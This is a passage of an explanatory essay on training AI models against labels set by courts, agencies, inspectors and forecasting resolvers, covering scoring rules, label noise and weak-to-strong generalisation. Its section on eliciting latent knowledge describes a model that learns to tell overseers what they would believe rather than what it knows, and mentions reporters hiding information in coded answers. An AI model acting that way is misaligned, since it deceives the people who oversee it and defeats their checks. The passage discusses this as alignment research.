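# Training and Evaluating AI on Outcomes Decided by Institutions

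## When the ground truth is a ruling

In machine learning, "ground truth" means the answers that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. Sometimes these come from a physical measurement, such as the rainfall in a gauge, but often they come from an institution. A court gives judgment, a statistical agency publishes a figure, a panel of doctors grades a scan, or the staff of a forecasting site settle a question as yes or no, and developers copy the result into their data. They use this data to build models that predict court decisions, read medical images, screen reports of child neglect, and forecast political and economic events. The people responsible for an answer may get it wrong, change their minds later, or never give one.

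The monthly US jobs report is a simple case. On 4 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that estimates employment, reported in *The Employment Situation* (2026) that nonfarm payrolls had fallen by 6,000 jobs in November. Economists had expected a gain of 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Suppose that in early November a forecasting model had assigned a probability of 0.8 to US employers adding at least 50,000 jobs that month. Its developers would now score that forecast against an outcome of "no".

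The underlying outcome, E, is what happened in the economy. It equals 1 if employers really added at least 50,000 jobs, whether or not anybody counted them. The ruling, R, is what the bureau published, which is an estimate from a survey of employers that the bureau goes on revising in later months. It equals 1 if the published figure is at least 50,000. On 4 December R was 0. E may also have been 0, but nobody observed it directly, and a forecaster who was right about the economy could still have lost points that morning. A ruling in this sense may be a judgment, a grade or an estimate, and the adjudicator is whichever person, body or procedure issues it.

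E can also exist without R. People were out of work in October 2025, but the bureau has no unemployment rate for that month because a government shutdown stopped it from collecting the data.

### Rulings that report a fact and rulings that make one

The payroll figure is an *evidential ruling*, meaning that the fact it records exists independently of the ruling. A pathologist's report that a tissue sample contains cancer and a coroner's finding that a man died of a heart attack are also evidential rulings. The cells were malignant or benign before anyone examined them, so the pathologist's report can be wrong.

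A *constitutive ruling* creates the fact it states. A doctor becomes licensed when a medical board grants the licence, so the board has no earlier fact to detect. A central bank's decision on its policy interest rate and a jury's choice of a literary prize winner work the same way. The novel the jury picks has won even if readers think it picked the wrong one.

An institution's ruling or report can either record a fact or create one, and the test is whether the fact would exist if the institution had never acted. People would still have jobs if no jobs report were published, but a licence exists only because a board granted it.

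A criminal conviction makes the defendant guilty in law, with consequences for his liberty and his record, even if he did not commit the offence. It is also evidence, of varying strength, that he did what the prosecution alleged. If a dataset has a column headed "convicted", a positive entry for an innocent man in prison is correct as a record of his legal status. But it becomes an error if developers read the column as "committed the offence", and they can't detect that error from the row itself.

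The wording of a question can determine whether a ruling is the event to forecast or evidence about that event. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained a language model on questions about real events, including whether consumer prices would show a yearly rise of at least 4.0% "in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March 2026 report". Those last words make the question about what the bureau publishes, and the bureau cannot be wrong about what it published. Without them, the question is about prices, and the report is evidence. A forecaster who thinks the bureau's method underestimates inflation should give different answers to the two versions.

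### Final and fallible

Legal philosophers have argued for more than a century over how a ruling relates to the thing it rules on. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that by the law he meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". People pay lawyers because judges command the force of the state and clients want to know when it will be used against them. Holmes therefore thought that anyone studying law as a business should look at it as a "bad man" would, someone who has no interest in ethics but wants to stay out of jail. The bad man wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, and does not care what follows from axioms of reason or morals. On this view a legal duty is a forecast, so the duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it.

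Holmes also thought a forecast should include only the facts that would affect the court's decision. A lawyer leaves out that his client wore a white hat when he made the contract, because he foresees that the court would act the same way whatever the client wore. Holmes asked his audience not to mistake this for cynicism, since he was setting morals aside in order to learn the law. His approach is sound advice for someone deciding whether to sue.

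The English philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that prediction could describe the client's position but never the judge's. In *Persistent Questions*, the first chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he considered a judge punishing an offender. The judge takes the rule as his guide and its breach as his reason for the punishment. A spectator might treat the rule as a sign that punishment is likely. That likelihood is real, but it is irrelevant to the judge because a prediction of what he will do gives him no reason to do it.

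Hart developed the idea with a game in a later chapter, *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*. Players can keep score without an official, each applying the scoring rule as honestly as he can. Once they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final, the score is, in a way, what he says it is, because no player's count can displace his. But the scoring rule hasn't changed, and the scorer's duty is to apply it. If he records a run when the batsman never moved, whether through an honest mistake or because he is drunk, the run counts even though his ruling is wrong.

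Hart contrasted this with a game he called "scorer's discretion", where the only rule is that the score is whatever the scorer says it is. In that game the scorer cannot be right or wrong, and a player who states the score can only be predicting what the scorer will say. In ordinary cricket, a player who insists there was no run when the scorer has counted one is applying the scoring rule, not predicting the scorer. He has no authority to settle the score, but he may well be correct. US Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson said of his own court that "we are infallible only because we are final", a remark William D. Blake quotes in comparing judges with baseball umpires. Hart would have agreed that the court's rulings are final, but not that this makes them infallible.

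The difference between the two games is partly one of degree. Hart wrote that the players are still playing cricket after a few bad rulings, but if bad rulings become frequent, or the scorer rejects the scoring rule, they are playing scorer's discretion. He also accepted that where a rule's wording doesn't settle a case, a guarded guess at what the court will do is often the most a lawyer can offer. In other cases, predictions succeed because judges treat rules as standards to follow, much as one can predict that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally.

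A model trained on a scorer's rulings has to learn the scoring rule, or something that agrees with it in ordinary cases, to predict most of them. To predict all of them as well as possible, it should also learn how the scorer's eyesight and drinking habits affect his rulings.

A decision that nobody can appeal may still have a right answer, so it helps to separate the senses of "discretion". Shiner (2011), in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, sets out three that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished. A decision-maker may have to use judgment rather than apply a standard mechanically, may make decisions that no other official can reverse, or may be bound by no standard from the relevant authority. A sergeant ordered to take the five most experienced men on patrol has discretion in the first sense, and one ordered to take any five he likes has it in the third. Dworkin held that Hart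 and other legal positivists had to credit judges with this third kind of discretion wherever the rules gave out. Shiner thinks the charge fails, in part because a court that follows its own earlier decisions has no superior in the way that a sergeant has a lieutenant. The distinction is also useful outside courts. When a forecasting site declares its settlements final, users learn that they can't appeal, but not whether a standard governs the settlements.

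Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, distinguished procedures by whether there is an independent standard for the right result and whether the procedure is sure to reach it. Dividing a cake meets both conditions if the person who cuts takes the last slice. A criminal trial meets only the first. The court should declare the defendant guilty if and only if he committed the offence, but it can follow every rule and still convict an innocent man. Rawls called this *imperfect procedural justice*. In *pure procedural justice*, there is no independent standard. For example, whatever distribution of cash results from a series of fair bets is fair, but only if people actually placed the bets.

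Evidential rulings resemble Rawls's example of a criminal trial and constitutive rulings resemble his example of gambling, but only loosely. A medical board creates licences but still has criteria to apply, so a licence can be both valid and a mistake. A lottery for scarce visas is closer to the gambling example. The difference matters when auditing a dataset, because an investigator can look for DNA years after a trial but can check only whether officials ran a lottery properly.

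### The institution and the resolver

In many AI datasets, two parties determine the label. A source institution acts or publishes something, and then a second party, the resolver, decides whether it meets the question's written criteria. Forecasters call this second step resolution.

The November jobs figure shows how the second step can produce different answers even when the first is clear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics described payroll employment as "essentially unchanged", while a PBS News headline about the same number said employers had cut 6,000 jobs. If the question were "Will US employers cut jobs in November 2026?", a resolver who went by the sign of the number would answer yes, and one who went by the bureau's description would answer no. Question writers try to prevent this by naming the release, the table and the threshold in advance, but they cannot foresee every problem,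 such as a government shutdown that leaves a table blank.

All three sample questions that Turtel and colleagues use to illustrate their task have this double structure. Besides the inflation report, they cover a Portuguese presidential runoff and whether the Trump administration would officially announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 2026. Such an announcement would be a constitutive act, since an official announcement exists only once an official makes it. But the label came from news articles published after the forecasting cutoff, so the resolver relied on journalists' accounts of the government's actions. The resolver never saw the model's forecast, which removes one obvious source of bias. The researchers also dropped every question they could not resolve unambiguously, which keeps the labels clean but removes exactly the cases where two careful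 resolvers might have disagreed.

Other researchers adopt someone else's resolutions unchanged. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tested five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 on 100 settled questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. They used the market's settlements as the answer key.

Errors in the two steps add up. In a hypothetical case where a source institution reports a yes-or-no fact correctly 95% of the time, a resolver reads the source correctly 98% of the time, and their errors are independent, the label matches the fact in 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 93.2% of cases. The second term covers cases where the resolver's error cancels the institution's.

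### Forecast, wait, score, update

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a program gives each one a numerical reward, and an update makes the better-rewarded outputs more likely. In *outcome-based* reinforcement learning, the reward depends on how things turned out rather than on anyone's opinion of the model's reasoning. In forecasting, the model reads what is known at some date and outputs a probability. After the question resolves, a formula compares the probability with the resolution, and the training program adjusts the model.

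Developers rarely wait for new questions to resolve. They use questions that have already resolved and hide all information from after a cutoff date, so the model has to predict outcomes that are already known. Turtel and colleagues built 8,041 of these questions from news events between July 2024 and January 2026, with horizons of 7 to 90 days. They trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions and kept 965 for testing.

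The usual formula for the third step is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the score for one question is (p − y)². A forecaster's overall score is the average over all questions, and lower scores are better. If a question resolves no, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.64 and a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.04. A forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25.

The Brier score is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that a forecaster gets the best score in expectation by reporting the probability that he or she actually believes. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov trace the score to Brier's work of 1950, in meteorology, and credit Gneiting and Raftery (2007) with establishing that honest reporting is the only optimum. The argument is short. Let q be the forecaster's real belief and p the report. The expected score is

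q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected score is lowest when p = q. With a belief of 0.3, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a hedge to 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 0. Many reasonable-looking formulas do not reward honesty in this way. If the penalty were the distance between p and y, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 0.3 and 0.30 for reporting 0, so training on it would push a model towards false certainty.

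To update the model, Turtel and colleagues had it answer each question eight times. The reward for each answer was its Brier score with the sign reversed (they also tried four other proper scoring rules), and the program compared each reward with the average of its group. For example, suppose the model gives four answers instead of eight to the question of whether payrolls will grow by at least 50,000. Its forecasts are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the question resolves no. The rewards are −0.04, −0.16, −0.36 and −0.64, with an average of −0.30. Subtracting the average gives +0.26, +0.14, −0.06 and −0.34, so the update makes the reasoning behind the two low forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the two high ones less likely. If the question had resolved yes, these four numbers would have applied in reverse order, and the update would have strengthened the reasoning behind the high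 forecasts instead.

Training with the Brier reward improved the model's forecasts by that same measure, lowering its Brier score on the 965 test questions from 0.186 to 0.165. A forecaster who gave every question a probability of 0.285, the share that resolved yes, would have scored about 0.204.

Every y in these calculations is an R, so a model trained on the jobs report may be learning how the labour market moves, how the bureau's estimates move, or some blend that nobody can separate from the scores alone. A payroll figure arrives within weeks, but a court of appeal may take years, and developers have to decide what to do with unresolved forecasts in the meantime. Where the criteria leave room for choice, a model may be learning the preferences of whoever resolved the questions. If its score then falls from 0.186 to 0.165, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from knowledge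 of the world rather than knowledge of the scorer.

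## What training on rulings rewards

If developers score a model against rulings with a proper scoring rule, the model does best by reporting the probability of each ruling. That is the desired probability when the ruling is constitutive, but when it is evidential, the probability that the adjudicator says yes can be far from the probability that the answer is yes.

### The probability of a ruling

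Let x stand for everything the model can read about a case before it makes a forecast. Three probabilities then describe the case:

- p = P(E = 1 | x) is the probability that the event really happens.
- s = P(R = 1 | E = 1, x) is the probability that the adjudicator records a yes if it happens.
- f = P(R = 1 | E = 0, x) is the probability that the adjudicator records a yes if it doesn't.

There are two routes to a ruling of yes. The event may happen and the adjudicator may recognise it, which has probability sp. Or the event may not happen and the adjudicator may record it anyway, which has probability f(1 − p). Adding the two gives the probability of a yes ruling, q:

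q = sp + f(1 − p) = f + (s − f)p.

In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved a general form of this formula in which s and f can differ from case to case.

As with any yes-or-no outcome, a forecast of r has an expected Brier score of (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when r = q. Reporting p instead worsens the expected score by (q − p)², as Liu and Chen (2018) show in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*. Other strictly proper scoring rules also have their optimum at q and differ only in how they penalize departures from it.

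Suppose a government inspectorate records whether each factory had a serious chemical leak in a given year. The true probability of a leak at a typical factory is 0.02. Inspectors record 90% of real leaks, and they also record a leak at 5% of the factories that had none. The probability that they record a leak at a typical factory is then q = 0.05 + 0.85 × 0.02 = 0.067, more than three times the true probability of a leak. Among 1,000 such factories, 20 have leaks, and the inspectors record 18 of them. They also record 49 leaks among the other 980. Most of the positive labels are therefore false, even though the inspectors are right about 95% of the time.

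Reporting 0.02 for these factories worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score by only 0.047², or about 0.002. Someone comparing two models on a leaderboard might not notice the difference. But an insurer who set premiums using the model with the better score would charge more than three times the right amount.

In a second example, the forecasting question is whether two governments will agree to a ceasefire by June, and a strict resolver accepts only a signed and published text. The true probability of an agreement is 0.90. The resolver says yes half the time if there is an agreement and 2% of the time if there isn't, so the probability of a yes ruling is q = 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.90 = 0.452.

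Reporting the true probability of 0.90 now worsens the expected score by 0.448², or about 0.20, which is nearly ten times the improvement that Turtel and colleagues obtained by training. Against the rulings, a forecaster who says 0.90 has an expected score of 0.448, compared with 0.248 for one who says 0.452 and 0.25 for one who always says 0.5. So a forecaster who understands the diplomacy perfectly does much worse than one who has no opinion. Against the agreements themselves, the forecast of 0.90 does better, with an expected score of 0.09 compared with 0.29 for the forecast of 0.452.

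Whether rulings overstate or understate the risk depends on whether false yeses outnumber missed ones, because q − p = f(1 − p) − (1 − s)p. The two terms cancel when p = f/(1 − s + f), which is one third for the factory inspectors. Their rulings overstate the risk at factories below that level and understate it at factories above. An institution's published total can therefore be about right while a model trained on its individual rulings is wrong about almost every case.

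### Random errors and predictable errors

If s and f are the same for every case, q is a straight-line function of p, and every forecast lies between f and s. A model trained on the inspectors' records would give 0.05 to a factory that can't leak and 0.90 to one that certainly will. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) describes a similar effect in forecasts of continuous quantities, where noise in the observations used for checking makes scoring rules favour more spread-out forecasts.

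As long as s is greater than f, the squeezing keeps cases in the same order. If the inspectorate can make extra visits to only 50 factories, the 50 with the highest forecasts are also the 50 with the highest true probabilities.

Decisions that depend on a threshold are less safe. Suppose an adjudicator has a 20% error rate in each direction. A policy of acting whenever the true probability exceeds 0.2 then needs a cut-off of 0.32 on the model's forecasts. Menon and colleagues show that when the two error rates are equal, only a cut-off of 0.5 stays the same. When the rates are unequal, that cut-off changes too. A ceasefire forecast of 0.30 from a model trained on the strict resolver's decisions corresponds to a true probability of 0.58, so an agreement is more likely than not.

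Errors that the model can predict from the case do more damage. Suppose the inspectorate has two offices. The northern office records 95% of leaks and wrongly records a leak in 5% of cases without one. The southern office is short of staff, and its corresponding rates are 60% and 1%. Two identical factories, one in each region, both have a true leak probability of 0.30. The model learns to forecast 0.32 for the northern factory and 0.187 for the southern one. It would also give a southern factory with a true probability of 0.50 a lower forecast (0.305) than the northern factory with 0.30.

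The model has learned the southern office's staffing problem as if it were a fact about southern factories. Removing the office's name from the data won't help if the postcode is still there. Models that predict individual judges are built to use regularities like this one, but here the developer wanted to predict leaks, and the model picked up the regularity by accident.

Menon and colleagues studied an intermediate case, in which adjudicators make more mistakes on difficult cases than on easy ones. They proved that the order of cases is preserved if the error rates are highest where the true probability is near one half and fall on both sides, provided that the gap between the error rates for the two labels also changes in the right direction. They tested this with images of handwritten 6s and 7s. After discarding images that a linear classifier couldn't cleanly separate, they flipped labels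 at random, with a probability that approached one half for the most confusable digits. With 30% of the training labels flipped, an ordinary linear model still classified 94.5% of the test images correctly, and an algorithm designed for such errors reached 95.7%. With 45% flipped, the figures were 68.7% and 80.9%.

These are good results for such bad labels, but they depend on the errors coming from difficulty alone and being equally likely in both directions. The southern office's errors don't come from difficulty alone, since it misses obvious leaks because nobody was free to visit.

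Whether an error is random or predictable also depends on the model and its inputs. The probabilities s and f are conditional on x, so if developers add the inspector's name, the date of the visit and the length of the report to the data, some mistakes that looked random become predictable. A more capable model can also predict more of these mistakes from the data it already has. Better inputs usually improve a model's forecasts of the world, and here they also improve its forecasts of the adjudicator's mistakes.

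### Correcting for known error rates

Someone who knows s and f can recover the true probability by rearranging the formula:

p = (q − f)/(s − f).

For the typical factory this gives (0.067 − 0.05)/0.85 = 0.02. If s equals f, the denominator is zero and no correction exists, because the adjudicator is just as likely to say yes whether or not the event happened.

When events are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the estimate of f. If the inspectors' false positive rate is 0.05 but an analyst believes it is 0.04, the corrected probability is 0.031 instead of 0.02. If the analyst believes it is 0.06, the corrected probability is 0.008. In both cases, an error of one percentage point changes the result by more than half. The correction also magnifies errors in the forecast because it divides them by s − f, which roughly doubles them for the strict resolver.

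A developer can apply the correction at either of two stages. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) applies it to the finished model's outputs, which leaves the trained network as it was. Liu and Chen change the score instead. Let S₁ be the ordinary Brier penalty for a forecast if the event happened and S₀ the penalty if it didn't. Their corrected penalty is

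- [(1 − f)S₁ − (1 − s)S₀]/(s − f) when the ruling is yes, and
- [sS₀ − fS₁]/(s − f) when the ruling is no.

Averaged over the adjudicator's errors, the corrected penalty equals the penalty the forecaster would have received against the underlying outcome, so reporting p is optimal again. If the governments in the ceasefire example do reach an agreement, the forecast of 0.90 receives an ordinary penalty of 0.01 against the truth. The corrected penalty is −0.82 if the strict resolver says yes and +0.84 if it says no. The two rulings are equally likely, so the corrected penalty also averages 0.01.

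Individual scores in the example average 0.01 but vary between −0.82 and +0.84, so the developer needs many more questions to tell a good forecaster from a bad one. Liu and Chen show that the variance grows as s and f get closer together.

*Replication Markets* (2020) proposed this kind of scoring for bets on whether published research findings would hold up when other scientists repeated the studies. Researchers can repeat only a small fraction of studies, so most bets would otherwise never settle. According to the paper, the remaining difficulty was finding a substitute for the truth whose error rates are known.

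### Why rulings alone do not give the error rates

A dataset of cases and rulings lets a developer estimate q. The trouble is that many combinations of p, s and f produce the same q. Each of these descriptions of the ceasefire question leads to a yes ruling with probability 0.452:

| Description | p | s | f | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement is likely and the resolver is strict | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.452 |
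| The resolver makes no mistakes | 0.452 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.452 |
| Agreement is less likely and the resolver is lenient | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.452 |

A million more rulings on similar questions would determine the values in the last column to several decimal places, but the values in the other three would remain as uncertain as before.

If the error rates are constant and the dataset includes some cases where the event certainly happened and others where it certainly didn't, the highest and lowest values of q are s and f. Machine-learning researchers call the existence of such cases the anchor point assumption, and *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) relies on earlier work for the result. But a developer has to know that such cases exist, and can't confirm that from the rulings. If no factory in the data is certain to leak, the highest forecast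 will be below s, and a developer who treats it as s will conclude that the inspectors miss more leaks than they do.

Constant error rates don't solve the problem unless something is known about those rates. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) reaches the conclusion in its title even under assumptions that make learning easier, namely that errors don't depend on the case and aren't too frequent. The "Bayes classifier" is the best possible rule for sorting cases into yes and no, and learning it is a more modest goal than recovering p.

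Error rates are harder to estimate when they vary between cases, because they can't be identified from the labels alone. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) address this by assuming that similar cases have similar error rates. This is plausible for people labelling photographs, who tend to confuse the same kinds of picture. It is less plausible for institutions, because two almost identical factories on either side of an administrative boundary may face very different inspectors.

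Repeated rulings on the same case help more. Liu and Chen suppose that three people judge each case and that their mistakes are independent once the truth is fixed. Say the event occurs in 30% of cases, and each person says yes with probability s = 0.9 when it occurred and f = 0.1 when it did not. One randomly chosen person then says yes in 34% of cases, two randomly chosen people both say yes in 25%, and all three say yes in 21.94%. These three observable rates give three equations for the three unknowns, which are s, f and how often the event occurs.

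The equations have exactly two solutions. The second is the mirror image, where the event occurs in 70% of cases and everybody usually gives the wrong answer. To choose between them, Liu and Chen also need to know whether the event occurs in more than half of all cases. *InstanT* (2023) states a related theorem that three informative labels for a single case are necessary and sufficient to identify that case's error rates.

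Most institutions rule on each case only once. When they rule more than once, the second decision-maker has usually read the first decision, so the errors are not independent. If three inspectors use the same faulty gas detector, they will agree, and the equations will overestimate their accuracy. In practice, a developer who wants to estimate s and f needs an audited subset, a sample of cases where someone has established the underlying outcome without relying on the ruling.

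### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model may have accurate information about the underlying outcome and still give answers that match the ruling. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) studied how developers could train a model to report such information. Their main example is an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a planned sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. The system then carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to people.

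A plan can produce good footage because the diamond is safe, or because somebody has stolen it and put a picture in front of the lens. To predict the footage correctly in the second case, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. So the developers add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases where people have watched the footage and labelled the answers.

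Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training could produce. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and converts it into a human answer. The *human simulator* predicts what a person who saw the footage would say. The two give the same answers, and so have the same training loss, wherever the human labels are correct. They differ when the footage would fool a person, which is when the developers need the reporter.

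The direct translator corresponds to an outcome predictor and the human simulator to a ruling predictor. With a perfect adjudicator, s = 1 and f = 0, so q = p and a scoring rule gives both predictors the same score. Which one training produces then depends on which it tends to find first.

Predictable mistakes in the labels break the tie in favour of the simulator. Suppose 50 of 10,000 training answers are wrong in ways that a good model of the labellers could predict, and both reporters answer with complete confidence. The translator answers those 50 questions correctly and receives the maximum Brier penalty of 1 on each, which gives it an average score of 0.005 across all 10,000. The simulator copies the mistakes and scores a perfect 0. Training therefore favours the simulator, and a developer who looked only at the scores would think it was the better model. Unpredictable mistakes do not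 have this effect, because both reporters are penalised for them.

Christiano and colleagues accept that, in some sense, avoiding the tilt would require labels with no systematic errors. But they consider the tie a more fundamental problem, because they see several ways to reduce the errors. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that it is wrong. They could train a second model to point out how the person might be mistaken. They could also find and recheck the few labels with an unusually large influence on the reporter. These methods all assume that the developer controls the labelling, but a developer using twenty years of existing inspection records can't ask the inspectors to leave the doubtful cases blank.

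Much of the report takes the form of a game. One player proposes a training method that should favour the translator, and the other describes a possible situation where the method would still produce something like the simulator.

| Proposal | Why it might work | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person secretly plans the tampering and then labels the footage | The planner knows about tricks that a viewer would miss | A reporter that reasons as well as possible with human concepts gets these cases right, but misses tampering that relies on physics no human understands |
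| AI assistants teach the labellers more about the world | Better-informed people make fewer mistakes | Training may give the predictor knowledge that would cost far more to put into a form people can understand |
| Penalise complicated reporters | Simulating a person requires a whole model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large and works in unfamiliar terms, translation may be more complicated still |
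| Penalise slow reporters | The translator can reuse calculations that the predictor has already done | Simulating a person may take less computation than searching a huge predictor |
| Penalise answers that don't fit together across cases | The simulator treats each case separately | A reporter may learn to satisfy every consistency check that people can devise |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a public contest for better proposals. The centre received 197 proposals in two months and awarded $274,000, including 32 prizes for proposals that overcame all the counterexamples published up to then. The organisers then found new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One popular idea was to reward a reporter if its answers helped a second AI system with some other task, on the theory that true answers are more useful than simulated human opinions. The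 organisers replied that the reporter could pass information in a hidden code, for instance through its answers to questions that people had no way to check.

A counterexample in this game only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however the predictor reasoned, and they did not estimate how often ordinary training produces a simulator. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. They showed that good scores on human-labelled answers are not evidence that a model is reporting the truth, since a simulator would score at least as well.

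### What a student inherits from its supervisor

Research on *weak-to-strong generalisation* gives some grounds for optimism. In this work, a less capable supervisor labels data for a more capable student, and the student sometimes ends up more accurate than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the design in 2023 as a stand-in for a future where people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A small language model plays the part of the human, and a large one plays the part of the advanced system (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*). *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) summarises the findings of this and later work: students could surpass their teachers but did not match students trained on correct labels.

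A student model can be more accurate than its supervisor because it doesn't copy every mistake. Suppose the factory inspectors record more leaks when a certain senior inspector is on duty. If the model's data doesn't include the duty rota or anything related to it, the model can't reproduce this pattern and learns only the average effect, a slightly higher rate of leaks everywhere. If the data includes the date of each visit and the rota follows the calendar, the model can learn the whole pattern.

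Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, worked out this idea precisely for students that learn linearly, such as a model that keeps its internal features fixed and adjusts only the weights on them. In the simplest version, the student finds the best fit to the labels among the functions it can represent. Its mean squared error is then the sum of one term for the part of the truth it can't represent and another for the part of the supervisor's error it can represent.

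The supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its value to the student. Li and Cai construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the largest component of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. In a larger simulated collection of supervisors with structured errors, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was only 0.34.

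If a student can represent every function of x, the first part of its error disappears and the second part equals the supervisor's entire error. The student then reports q, and its error on each case is q − p, as in the original formula. So the protection that Li and Cai describe comes from the student's limitations, and it is weaker for a model that can represent more of the patterns in an adjudicator's behaviour.

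Using several supervisors doesn't remove the problem if they share an error. In one of Li and Cai's examples, each case has three hidden quantities, u, z and v, and an independent coin toss sets each to +1 or −1. The first supervisor labels the case 2u + z + v and the second labels it −2u + z − v. The student can represent u and z but not v. The truth is either ½u + v in every case or −½u − v in every case.

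The labels are the same whichever truth holds, so no amount of unlabelled data can show which one does, yet the developer's best choice depends on it. If the truth is ½u + v, the first supervisor has a mean squared error of 3.25 and a student trained on its labels has 4.25, so the developer should use the supervisor directly. If the truth is −(½u + v), the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so training the student is worthwhile.

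Both supervisors also add z to their labels, although z is not part of the truth in either version. Subtracting one set of labels from the other cancels z, so studying their disagreements would never reveal it. Averaging the two sets leaves only z. In general, comparing labels can't reveal a shared error, because the labels would be the same if the truth were higher by some amount and every supervisor's error were lower by that amount. Likewise, ten inspectors who follow a manual that overlooks one type of leak will agree about it, but their agreement can't show whether the manual is right.

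Correct labels supply the missing information, and Li and Cai show that few are needed. To choose how much weight to give each supervisor, the developer needs to learn at most as many quantities as there are supervisors minus one, so at most four for five supervisors, however many features the student has. The expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is roughly proportional to the number of these quantities divided by the number of correct labels, so doubling the labels roughly halves the loss. In simulations with two, four and eight unknown quantities, the results were within about 1% of the theory.

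Deciding whether a student would improve on its supervisors can also take few correct labels. In simulations where all the comparisons were equivalent, about 100 to 110 labels were enough to keep the chance of any wrong decision to 10%, for anywhere from 2 to 256 comparisons. When the comparisons were independent, the number of labels needed rose from 175 for 2 comparisons to 749 for 256.

The student can still make errors after this gap is closed. In the example with u, z and v, correct labels would lead the developer to the best weights, 5/8 and 3/8, but the student would still have a mean squared error of 2, half of it from the shared error z. A developer could also use the correct labels to model the student's remaining errors, but Li and Cai's comparisons don't cover such combined methods. A random sample of correct labels can also miss rare cases. If one type of factory makes up 1%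 of the data, there is a 37% chance that 100 randomly chosen labels will include none.

Li and Cai's theory covers squared error, the form of the Brier score, but leaves other proper scoring rules open. It also requires all the supervisors' labels to go through the same linear learner. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model changes the internal features as well as the weights on them, so the exact results don't carry over. All their experiments use synthetic data.

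Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a filter on questions with known answers to estimate when a weak language model, the teacher, was right. They then trained student models only on the teacher's labels that the filter rated most likely to be correct. In one test on general-knowledge questions, the teacher answered 43.1% correctly and a larger student answered 73.8% before any further training. Training on a random selection of the teacher's labels raised the student's score only to 74.7%. Training on the filtered labels raised it to 80.9%, almost as high as the 81.2% it reached when trained on correct answers. The filter worked on new sets of questions in the same format, but it was less reliable when applied to a different kind of task, such as chess puzzles instead of multiple-choice questions.

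Somerstep and colleagues are less hopeful about methods that use no correct labels for the task. In their mathematical model, training a student on biased labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes, even if the strong model rewrites the labels first. They describe another procedure that would remove the error, but call it idealised and say it may not be practical for real tasks.

The filter that Uzunoğlu and colleagues built uses the weak teacher's internal activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer. These contain clues about whether the answer is correct. Inspectorates and courts have no activations, but a developer could train a filter on the written reasons for each decision instead. The developer would still need cases where someone had independently determined whether the decision was right.

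## Predicting courts and predicting judges

Legal judgment prediction is the use of statistical models to predict what a court will decide. The label is the court's ruling, such as whether a state violated someone's human rights, which parent a child will live with, or how long a prison sentence will be. The input is usually text about the case, most often the facts section of the published judgment. Some researchers instead represent each case as a set of features, such as whether each parent has a job. Older systems count words and phrases and fit a simple classifier to the counts, while newer ones use neural networks, including large language models.

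In 2004 a statistical model correctly predicted 75% of US Supreme Court outcomes, compared with 59% for leading academics, according to Legal Futures' *The robot judge*. In 2016 Aletras and colleagues reported 79% accuracy on 584 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, though *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) notes that critics got lower figures with similar methods on larger datasets. Both results should be compared with a baseline. In the US Supreme Court, always betting on the party bringing the appeal is right nearly 68% of the time, because the Court tends to accept appeals that have a plausible chance of success.

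Most of these labels are constitutive rulings, meaning that the ruling itself creates the outcome. A custody order, for example, determines where a child will live, so a model that learns a judge's habits is doing what its developers asked. But a model can also score well for reasons that have little to do with the law or the judge.

### One judge or many

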